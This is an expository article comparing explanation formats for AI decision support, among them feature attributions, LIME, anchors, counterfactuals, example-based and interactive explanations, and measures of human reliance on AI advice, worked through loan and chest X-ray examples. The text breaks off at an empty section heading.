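# Explanation formats for AI decision support: interactive, contrastive and example-based explanations compared

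## AI advice, trust and how reliance is measured

In AI decision support, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a doctor checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia may see the system's output beside the image, such as "pneumonia" with a probability of 85%. The doctor can agree or disagree, and signs the report either way. Loan officers and fraud analysts work with similar systems. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual argument for keeping a person in charge, which is that people can complement the system by overriding its advice when that advice is wrong.

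Many such systems also explain their advice. The software may highlight the patch of lung that most influenced its answer, show what change to the image would have reversed that answer, or put similar X-rays from earlier patients next to the current one. Some tools also let the doctor question the system, or alter the input and watch the result. Exploring a tool this way takes more time and effort than glancing at a highlighted patch, so the choice of format depends in practice on when the extra effort improves decisions.

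An explanation should help the user judge whether a particular piece of advice is right. A doctor may know that the system is right on 80% of X-rays, but that figure doesn't show whether it is right about the one on the screen. If the explanation highlights a metal marker at the edge of the film, the doctor has a reason to discount the advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, describe a subtler way an explanation might help, in which no single factor stands out when the system is unsure, and this makes the user more cautious.

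### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that a person feels or reports about the system, while reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows or rejects the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A doctor with forty X-rays left to read may accept the system's answers despite doubting them, and a colleague who trusts the system may still overrule it on an X-ray she feels sure about.

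Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Avoiding both is often called "appropriate reliance" in the literature. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or follows the system and how often the system is right. It matters a great deal whether this match is checked overall or case by case, as a small example from Schoeffer and colleagues shows. An AI system advises on ten yes-or-no decisions and gets seven right, and the user follows its advice seven times. The match looks perfect overall, but all ten final decisions are correct if the user rejected the three wrong answers, and only four are correct if the user rejected three right ones.

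Zhang and colleagues therefore want trust to be calibrated case by case. They distinguish this from raising trust, which many developers of explanations had aimed to do, because raising people's trust in an inferior system deceives them.

### Perceived and demonstrated trust

Researchers have often studied trust by asking people about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, distinguishes perceived trust, which researchers measure with questionnaires, from demonstrated trust, which they infer from what people do.

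*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on explainable AI (XAI) in which trust and reliance diverged. In the study, 360 online participants sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. They practised on five mushrooms with the AI system's output and an explanation in view, then faced 20 new ones without either. For each new mushroom, they could answer themselves or delegate the decision to the system. A correct outcome earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 or 25 depending on the group. Nearly nine in ten participants had little or no knowledge of mushrooms, and they erred on 44.8% of the cases they decided themselves, compared with about 20% for the system. They still decided 65% of the cases themselves. At those error rates and with the harsher penalty, delegating a mushroom gains about 7 points on average, while deciding alone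 loses about 3. Yet participants reported more trust in the system after this round than before it.

Participants delegated 35% of cases to the system without seeing its recommendation. Doing so requires more trust than accepting advice they can read, so this figure is weak evidence of how often they would have followed a visible recommendation. But anyone who saw only the final questionnaires would have concluded that participants were ready to use the system, when they were unwilling to delegate most cases.

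Self-reported reliance on an AI system is more closely linked to behaviour when people see the system's advice, but the link is still loose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and their tendency to follow the system's recommendations, so self-report accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The link is probably loose partly because a questionnaire covers the system as a whole, while each decision depends on one case, the user's own view of it and the consequences of a mistake.

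### Measures of reliance

The most direct measure of behaviour is the acceptance rate, which researchers can calculate separately for right and wrong advice. If a doctor follows 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, she under-relies on the AI in 10% of the cases where it is right and over-relies on it in 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Some experimenters report only the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the advice. This figure doesn't separate right advice from wrong, and it includes cases in which the doctor would have made the same decision without the advice.

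Experimenters ask people for a first answer before showing them the AI system's advice, so that they can distinguish the advice's influence from coincidental agreement. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 papers used this two-step procedure.

Recording people's first answers also lets researchers sort switches by who was right. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give formulas for two measures that do this. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where they were initially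 right and the system was wrong. Suppose a doctor's first reading is wrong and the system is right on 10 X-rays, and the doctor switches on 6 of them. On 8 others, the doctor is initially right and the system is wrong, and the doctor keeps the first reading on 5. Relative AI reliance is then 0.6 and relative self-reliance is 0.625. A doctor who switched every time would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both measures alongside accuracy under initial disagreement, which for this doctor is 11 correct answers out of 18, or 61%.

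The two-step procedure records an unaided answer before the AI output appears, which many workplaces do not do, and a person who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. For these reasons Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study decisions in which the advice is present from the start. However, Casolin and colleagues point out that such an experiment cannot show whether the advice influenced a decision or the person would have made the same one without it.

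Final accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, appears in 16 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It has to be judged against a standard, and a demanding one is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI system together are more accurate than either alone. This requires the person to have knowledge that the system lacks.

Zhang and colleagues found that showing people an AI system's confidence improved the calibration of their trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. Their 72 participants judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the system's confidence in each prediction switched to its answer more readily when its confidence was high. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the system 75%, but the cases in which the system was unsure were also hard for people, so relying on their own judgement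 in those cases did not make them more accurate.

### How accuracy can rise while discernment falls

Final accuracy can also improve when an explanation leads users to follow more wrong advice. Suppose an AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. A user follows 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. An added explanation makes all the advice more convincing, and these rates rise to 96% and 80%. Because each case has only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice is always correct, so the user's final accuracy rises from 80% to 80.8%.

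| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 76.8 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80.8 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 30 points | 16 points |

Accuracy rises by 0.8 of a case, which puts the user slightly above the system's own score of 80. But the user now follows 16 wrong answers instead of 12, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, a simple measure of how well the user tells them apart, has nearly halved. Accuracy rises only because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so a gain of 6 points on 80 cases outweighs a loss of 20 points on 20 cases. If following a wrong answer did more than 1.2 times the harm of rejecting a right one, the explanation would make the overall outcome worse.

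The gap narrows partly because rates crowd together as they approach 100%. An index from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish a signal from noise, allows for this by converting each rate to a position on the normal curve before subtracting. On that index, the user's discernment still falls, but more mildly, from 1.03 to 0.91.

Experimenters often find that explanations make people more likely to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of input. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not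 evidence that the explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong, as the paper acknowledges.

Experiments should at least report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, but these rates classify decisions by how the case turned out. A doctor who follows advice that had a 95% chance of being right counts as over-relying if it turns out wrong, even though she chose well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance for lacking a statistical basis, and they point to a contradiction that follows from it. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI system alone, this suggests that the person should have followed the system more. Yet researchers who sorted the errors in such experiments found that most came from following wrong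 advice, which suggests that the person should have followed it less.

Their alternative starts from an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the system's answer, knows how reliable each answer is in such a case, and picks the better bet every time. Her expected score, $R$, is the ceiling. The floor, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of two blunt policies, always siding with the person or always siding with the system. A real user scores $B$. The last quantity, $R^m$, is the best score open to someone who sides with the system exactly as often as the real user does when the two disagree, but who picks the occasions ideally. With $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, the user's shortfall splits into two parts:

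$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the ceiling is 88% correct, the floor is 80%, and the user gets 82% but could get 86% by siding with the system equally often in the best-chosen cases. Reliance loss, which comes from siding with the system too often or too rarely, is (88 − 86)/8, or 0.25. Discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases, is (86 − 82)/8, or 0.5. If users misjudge how good the system is, telling them its accuracy may be enough, but users who cannot tell when to side with it need better information displays or a stronger incentive to think.

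Guo and colleagues note in passing that an explanation would not change any choice made by an ideal decision-maker, because she already has the full case and the system's answer, and the explanation adds no information to them. If so, explanations can help only because real users are short of time, attention or skill, which puts a format that requires a lot of all three at a disadvantage.

### What EU law requires

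Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, addresses over-reliance directly. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, identifies challenges in enforcing the awareness requirement. Article 86, on the European Commission's site, gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. Neither article prescribes a format for explanations, and Article 14 refers only to "the interpretation tools and methods available". Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment, education and access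 to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

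## How feature, rule, counterfactual and example explanations are made

When a system recommends refusing a loan, the loan officer may want to know why it did so, why it did not recommend approval, what would have changed the recommendation, or how similar applicants fared. Each question needs a different computation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni and colleagues, 2018) sorts explanations by six such questions. "Why" explanations identify the features (the recorded facts about a case) that led to the answer. "Why-not" or contrastive explanations account for the difference between the answer and the foil (the alternative the user expected). "How-to" explanations give a change to the input that would produce a different answer, and "what-else" explanations show similar cases with the same or a similar answer. "How" explanations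 describe the whole model, and "what-if" explanations show how the output responds to new inputs, which some tools let the user enter.

These questions don't correspond one-to-one with explanation formats. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) assigns feature attributions to "why", "why-not" and "how", counterfactuals to "how-to", and examples to "what-else". But an attribution may not answer the officer's "why-not" question, because it compares the applicant with a reference that the designer picked, and the officer may have had a different comparison in mind.

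In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) started from the algorithms instead, and looked for outputs that people without technical training could read. Three of their twelve forms use features: attribution, the curve that relates one feature to the outcome, and the joint effect of several features. Three use examples, which can be similar, typical or counterfactual cases. Two use rules, as a list of if-then statements or a decision tree. The other four are background information: the input, the output, the dataset and the system's performance. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) had earlier combined the two approaches in *Questioning the AI*. They used existing algorithms to write a bank of questions that users might ask, then took it to interviews with 20 design practitioners.

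Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case, while a global one covers the model as a whole. An officer reviewing one case mostly needs a local explanation, and an auditor checking the system for bias needs a global one. Researchers don't always agree on how to classify a format. Haag classes examples as global, whereas Jin and colleagues class similar cases as local.

### A loan model

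An invented model makes the formats easier to compare:

$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.08 \times \text{debt ratio} + 0.2 \times \text{years in job} - 0.1$$

Income is in thousands a year and the debt ratio is a percentage. The model recommends approval if the score is 0 or above. The applicant earns 40, has a debt ratio of 45% and has been in the job for 1 year, written (40, 45, 1). The score is 2.0 − 3.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −1.5, so the model recommends refusal. The average applicant, (50, 30, 5), scores +1.0.

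| Question | Format for one case | Result for this applicant | Whole-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this answer? | Feature attribution | Against the average applicant: income −0.5, debt −1.2, years in job −0.8 | Average size of each feature's attributions |
| When does the answer stay the same? | Rule | Debt at least 45% and at most 1 year in job: refused, if income is under 70 | Full rule list or decision tree |
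| What would change it? | Counterfactual | Debt 26.25%, or income 70, or 8.5 years in job | The boundary between approval and refusal |
| What else is like it? | Similar cases | (42, 44, 2), refused; (45, 24, 2), approved | Typical cases for each answer |

The three-weight model is useful here because anyone can check each explanation against the arithmetic. Nobody would need these explanations for a model this small, since the formula is a complete explanation, but commercial models can have hundreds of features and no readable formula.

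### Feature attributions

An additive feature attribution divides the gap between the model's output and a reference output among the features. The reference is typically the average output or the output for some baseline input, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes. This applicant's output is −1.5 and the reference is +1.0, so the gap is −2.5. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the formula for a linear model with independent features, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, which is the feature's weight times its difference from the average. Income contributes 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5, debt −0.08 × (45 − 30) = −1.2, and years in job 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8.

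The division is less obvious when features interact. Suppose the model deducted one more point from anyone with debt above 40% and less than two years in the job. The applicant would score −2.5, and the extra point would belong to neither feature alone. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a joint payoff among players, divide it by averaging over every order in which the features could switch from the reference values to the applicant's:

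$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others keep the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Debt lowers the score by 1.2 in the half of the orders where it switches before years in job, and by 2.2 in the other half, where it switches afterwards and triggers the deduction. Debt therefore gets the average, −1.7. Years in job gets −1.3 by the same reasoning, and income stays at −0.5.

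Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on a proof that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes $v$ as given. Someone still has to decide what the score would be "without" a feature, and this choice affects the result.

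In the loan model, using the approved past applicant (45, 24, 2) as the reference instead of the average applicant changes the attributions to −0.25 for income, −1.68 for debt and −0.2 for years in job. Years in job now accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, down from about a third against the average applicant. Both sets are valid Shapley values for the same decision. An officer who wonders why this applicant fared worse than the approved one needs a direct comparison between the two, but the usual display compares against the average.

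Designers also choose how to treat correlated features. Lundberg and Lee define $v$ as the expected output given the known features. If people with short job histories tend to earn less, learning that someone has been in a job for one year also lowers their expected income. A feature that the model ignores, such as age, can then receive an attribution because it carries information about income. Designers can avoid this by treating the features as independent, but the software then runs the model on unlikely combinations, such as the highest salaries with the shortest careers. The number of sets $S$ doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so SHAP usually estimates the values from samples.

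An attribution doesn't show how far a feature would have to move to change the answer. Debt has the largest attribution, but the applicant would still score −0.3 if their debt ratio were the average 30% and nothing else changed. An attribution also doesn't show interactions between features. In the version with the extra deduction, half a point of debt's −1.7 would disappear after another year in the job.

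### Local approximations and heat maps

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's formula. The software makes many variants of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The weights of this stand-in are the explanation:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

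In this formula, $f$ is the model, $g$ is the linear stand-in, $z$ is a variant, and $z'$ is a simplified description of that variant, such as a list of the words it contains. $D$ measures distance, $\sigma$ sets the neighbourhood's width, and $\Omega$ keeps the stand-in simple, in practice by capping the number of features.

A linear fit to the loan score returns the slopes 0.05, −0.08 and 0.2 for any neighbourhood, because the score is linear. The slopes of a fit to the yes-or-no recommendation depend on $\sigma$, a setting that the officer never sees. If $\sigma$ is small, nearly every variant with significant weight is a refusal, and the slopes are close to zero. If it is larger, the neighbourhood includes some approvals, and debt gets a negative slope.

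The variants are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the resulting uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant variants count for little. This is a reasonable defence against a few odd samples, but it does not help users choose how wide the neighbourhood should be. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's usual settings can violate the properties that Shapley values satisfy, and they derive a weighting that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values.

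Even so, a rough local approximation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not generalize.

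For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys out different combinations of them. On the chest X-ray from the previous section, it would highlight the patches that raise the pneumonia score most. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, $|\partial f / \partial x_p|$, and colour the pixels accordingly. They are much faster because a gradient needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME took around 10 minutes per image on the large network that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2016. The two kinds of map can disagree. If the pneumonia score is already close to its maximum, tiny changes to any pixel may barely affect it, even though covering the diseased patch would lower it a great deal.

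A heat map shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. A bright patch over the lung could mean the model responds to cloudy tissue, the edge of a rib or a tube. Some evidence has no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a prediction that no selection of patches can explain.

### Rules

Readers of a linear explanation cannot easily tell which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, illustrate this with a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The word "not" counts in favour of a positive label in "This movie is not bad", and someone might wrongly expect it to do so in "not good" as well. Their alternative, an anchor, is a set of conditions that the case meets and under which the model almost always gives the same answer. Two quantities describe an anchor $A$:

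$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\big], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

$D$ is a distribution of possible cases, and $A(z)$ is 1 if case $z$ meets the conditions. Among the cases that meet the conditions, precision is the share for which the model gives the same answer as for the original case $x$. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions.

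Suppose that 80 of 1,000 loan applicants have debt of at least 45% and at most 1 year in the job. The model refuses 77 of them and approves the other three, who are the only ones earning 70 or more. The rule "if debt is at least 45% and time in the job is at most 1 year, the applicant is refused" has a coverage of 8% and a precision of 96%, which meets the 95% threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use. Adding the condition "income is under 70" raises precision to 100% and lowers coverage to 7.7%. The figure of 70 comes from the model's formula, in which even the best-placed applicants under the rule, with exactly 45% debt and 1 year in the job, need an income of 70 to reach a score of 0.

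The software cannot check every rule, because the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions. It starts with an empty rule that covers everyone, adds the condition that raises precision most, and repeats this until the rule very probably meets the threshold. To save time, it draws further samples mainly for the candidate rules that could still prove the most precise. For a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club, one anchor was a FICO score (a US credit rating) of at most 649, which was enough for the prediction "bad loan". For applicants with scores between 649 and 699, the rule also included the loan amount.

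A rule does not show that debt weighs more than years in the job, what the model does with an applicant whose debt is 44%, or how to get a different answer. Haag calls anchors the logical opposite of counterfactuals because they describe changes that leave the prediction unchanged. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the method has to cut continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no rule if the precision requirement is too strict. Ribeiro and colleagues add that cases near the model's decision boundary may need longer rules. This is a drawback for decision support, because an officer is most likely to want help with borderline applicants.

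### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives different values for some features that would have led to a different answer, with everything else constant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns this into a search for the closest such case $x'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

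The first term penalises a case whose output is far from the desired output $y'$, and $d$ penalises distance from the original case. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature typically varies and puts features measured in thousands, percentages and years on a common scale. The software raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Suppose the deviations are 10 for income, 8 for debt and 3 for years in job, and the target is a score of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the search stops at a debt ratio of 36%, where the applicant is still refused, because going further would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, the search stops at 27.2%, and the result approaches 26.25% as $\lambda$ grows. Lowering the debt ratio to 26.25% has a distance of 18.75/8 = 2.34, compared with 3.0 for raising income to 70 and 2.5 for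 reaching 8.5 years in the job. Summing absolute differences also tends to favour changing few features. An income of 50 with a debt ratio of 32.5% would also bring the score to 0, but at a distance of 2.56.

Which change is closest depends on the scale, however. If the deviation for years in job were 4 instead of 3, that distance would fall to 1.88, and the recommended change would be to stay in the job for another seven and a half years, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

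Closeness and few changes remain the standard requirements, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) restates both. But one close counterfactual may be useless to an applicant who cannot reduce her debts. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore generate a set of $k$ counterfactuals with a method called DiCE:

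$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{yloss}\big(f(c_i), y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j)}$$

The loss in the first term drops to zero once a counterfactual is safely across the boundary, so this term doesn't push it any further. The determinant of $K$ ranges from close to 1 when the counterfactuals are far apart to close to 0 when two nearly coincide. For the loan applicant, "debt 26.25%" paired with "income 70" gives 0.87, while "debt 26.25%" paired with "debt 26%" gives 0.02. Users can also set limits, such as a maximum income.

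Mothilal and colleagues tested how much a set of counterfactual examples conveys about the model. They trained a simple classifier that gives each new case the same answer as the nearest counterfactual example, as a rational reader might. It reproduced the model's local behaviour about as accurately as LIME. The test used this classifier in place of people, who may not extrapolate as sensibly.

Another variant replaces single values with ranges, as Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) did in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. The loan model approves everyone with an income of 50 to 60, debt of 20% to 30% and 1 to 3 years in the job, since even the weakest combination scores +0.2. A reader learns more about the boundary from these ranges than from a single point on it.

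Counterfactuals leave out how one feature affects another in real life. In the counterfactual, an income of 70 is enough, but if the applicant takes a new job that pays 72, her years in the job go back to 0 and her score is −0.1. Mothilal and colleagues filter out some impossible combinations, such as a higher degree at a younger age, but someone has to supply the causal knowledge. The problem is worse in images, where a change too small for a person to see can reverse a classifier's answer and so count as a counterfactual without explaining anything to the user.

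A counterfactual also doesn't show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* uses race as an example. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but if it doesn't, the decision may still have depended on race. When a system has many possible answers, someone must choose the foil, which is the alternative answer the counterfactual should lead to. The loan model has only one alternative to refusal, but a doctor may want to know why the system suggested pneumonia and not heart failure, and a counterfactual that leads to "healthy" would not help her.

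### Similar, typical and influential cases

The simplest example-based method retrieves the past cases closest to the current one, $\arg\min_i d(x_i, x)$. On the scale used for the counterfactuals, the refused applicant (42, 44, 2) is 0.66 away and the approved one (45, 24, 2) is 3.46 away. Jin and colleagues allow similar cases to have either answer, whereas the definition from Mohseni and colleagues would exclude the approved applicant. Including him gives the officer a contrasting case, but he differs from the current applicant on all three features, so the officer has to work out that debt accounts for most of the gap.

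Pixel-by-pixel distances are of little use for comparing images, because shifting an X-ray by a few millimetres changes almost every pixel. The software can instead use the list of numbers, $h(x)$, that a neural network computes from the image in its inner layers, and retrieve the cases with the smallest $d(h(x_i), h(x))$. These cases are similar in the network's internal representation, but what they have in common may not be obvious to a doctor, and it may be something that should not matter, such as the make of the scanner.

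Prototypes are typical cases for a given answer. Jin and colleagues define a typical case as the one for which the model gives that answer with the highest probability. By this definition, the typical refused applicant is an extreme one. An applicant at (20, 70, 0) scores −4.7 and would be chosen as the prototype over anyone near the middle of the group. Other algorithms come closer to the everyday meaning of "typical". For example, k-medoids picks the actual case with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. MMD-critic also shows "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly.

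Influence functions find the training cases that did most to shape the answer. The direct way to measure a training case's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the score changes, but this is too slow to repeat thousands of times. Influence functions estimate the change from the trained model:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

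Here $z$ is the removed case, $n$ the number of training cases, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L(z)$ the model's error on $z$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained parameters. The estimate assumes that removing one case moves the parameters only slightly, and for large networks $H$ must also be approximated. The most influential cases may look nothing like the current one. For example, a borrower with a debt ratio of 90% who defaulted years ago could have had a large effect on the weight for debt, but an officer who saw his file beside this applicant's might not understand why it was relevant.

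With example explanations, readers have to work out the reasoning themselves. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, argue that examples cannot faithfully represent the model's answer when they differ too much from the current case. For instance, if the loan officer averages the two past applicants' scores, weighting each by closeness as $1/(1+d)$, she gets −0.65, which has the right sign but is less than half the size of the true −1.5.

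*Comparables XAI* takes its remedy from estate agents, who estimate a house's price by starting from the price of a similar house that has sold and adjusting for the differences. The officer would start from the refused applicant's −1.12 and subtract 0.1 for the lower income, 0.08 for the higher debt and 0.2 for the shorter time in the job, which gives exactly −1.5. Linear adjustments like these are inaccurate when the model's score is nonlinear, so Zhang, Ren and colleagues trace a path from the past case to the current one in small steps that follow the model. This was the most faithful version in their tests, but it gives the user considerably more to read than two examples alone.

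An officer also needs to know what the label on a past case means. "Approved" could mean that the model's output was approval, that an earlier officer approved the loan, or that the customer repaid it, and only repayment is evidence that approval was right.

### Written explanations and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer, whether or not it is convincing. Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model, because anyone can feed the changed case into it and see the new answer. LIME describes a stand-in for the model, so its faithfulness depends on how well the stand-in fits, which the software can measure and display. An anchor is faithful up to its stated precision. None of these formats gives a complete explanation. "A debt ratio of 26.25% would have led to approval" is true of the loan model, but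 an officer could wrongly conclude from it that income played no part.

When a language model explains its own advice in writing, there is no built-in check that the explanation reflects the computation that produced the advice. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The advice and the explanation depend on the same case, but a model trained on many thousands of written loan decisions can fluently produce the reasons a careful officer would give, whether or not those reasons affected its advice.

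In other systems, a separate model makes the prediction and the language model only puts computed results into words. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) takes this approach. When a classifier predicts that a person earns less than $50,000 a year, DiCE generates five altered versions of that person that the classifier predicts earn more, and a language model turns such sets into an explanation for the user. This is safer because a developer can check each sentence against the counterfactuals behind it. The language model can still omit a counterfactual, or present a statement about the classifier as advice on what the person should do in life.

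Suppose a language model wrote this about the loan applicant: "The application was refused because the applicant has only recently started the job." This sounds sensible but is only partly true. With 5 years in the job, the applicant would score −0.7 and still be refused, whereas a debt ratio of 26% would lead to approval. A sentence about missed payments would sound just as sensible but would be false, since the loan model has no data on payments. Developers can test any written explanation by changing the factors it names, changing those it omits, and comparing the effects on the decision, but readers who have only the explanation can't do this.

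### Facts missing from the data

Suppose the applicant has signed a contract for a job that pays 80 and starts next month, but the bank's records still show an income of 40. With an income of 80 and 0 years in the job, she would score +0.3, so the model would recommend approval.

None of the formats would reveal the contract. The attribution for income remains −0.5, the rule still applies because the recorded income is under 70, and the counterfactuals and retrieved past cases are the same. A language model working from the file has no information about the contract either. The methods compute explanations from the model, the recorded values and, for examples, the past cases, so two applicants with the same three numbers get the same explanation even if only one of them has a new job. More faithful explanations would not help, because even a perfectly faithful one would describe a decision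 made without the contract.

Counterfactuals are the most useful format for an officer who already knows about the contract, since "income 70" shows that a higher salary could reverse the answer. An officer who doesn't know about it might get more from a list of the inputs, one of the plainest forms in the EUCA catalogue. If she sees that the model used only current income, debt and years in the job, she could be prompted to ask whether any of them is about to change.

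## What users can do with an interactive explanation

An interactive tool can let an officer who knows about the applicant's new job set the income to 80 and the time in the job to 0, and see at once that the model would recommend approval. Researchers also use "interactive" for tools that let users request more detail, change how the software generates an explanation, search past cases by their own criteria, or ask questions in words. These activities take different amounts of effort and give the user different information.

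*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 user studies of interactive explanations and sorts the techniques into three groups. Selective techniques let users choose what to look at, mutable ones let them change something and see a new result, and dialogic ones involve an exchange with the system. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the taxonomy's nine techniques: clarify, arrange, filter or focus, reconfigure, simulate, compare, progress, answer and ask. Clarify and simulate are the most common.

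| What the user does | Closest technique | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Opens more detail | Clarify (selective) | Clicks on "debt" to see the average applicant's ratio |
| Changes an input | Simulate (mutable) | Sets debt to 32% and reads the new answer |
| Changes how the explanation is generated | Reconfigure (mutable) | Requests a counterfactual that leaves debt as it is |
| Searches past cases | Filter or focus (selective) | Looks up borrowers with debt between 30% and 40% |
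| Asks in words | Ask (dialogic) | Types "What if his debt were 32%?" |

Image explanations can be interactive in the same ways. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested mock-ups for a system that identifies bird species. One version had a slider that showed or hid parts of the explanation by importance. Another showed missing details, such as the names of bird parts, when users hovered over the image. These two versions only changed how much of a finished explanation users could see. A third let users edit the bird and see whether the prediction changed, which gave them new information about the model.

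A typed question often leads to the same computation as a slider or a menu, but the officer doesn't have to know which control to use. For example, the typed question about a debt of 32% gets the same answer as entering 32 in a box.

### Changing the inputs

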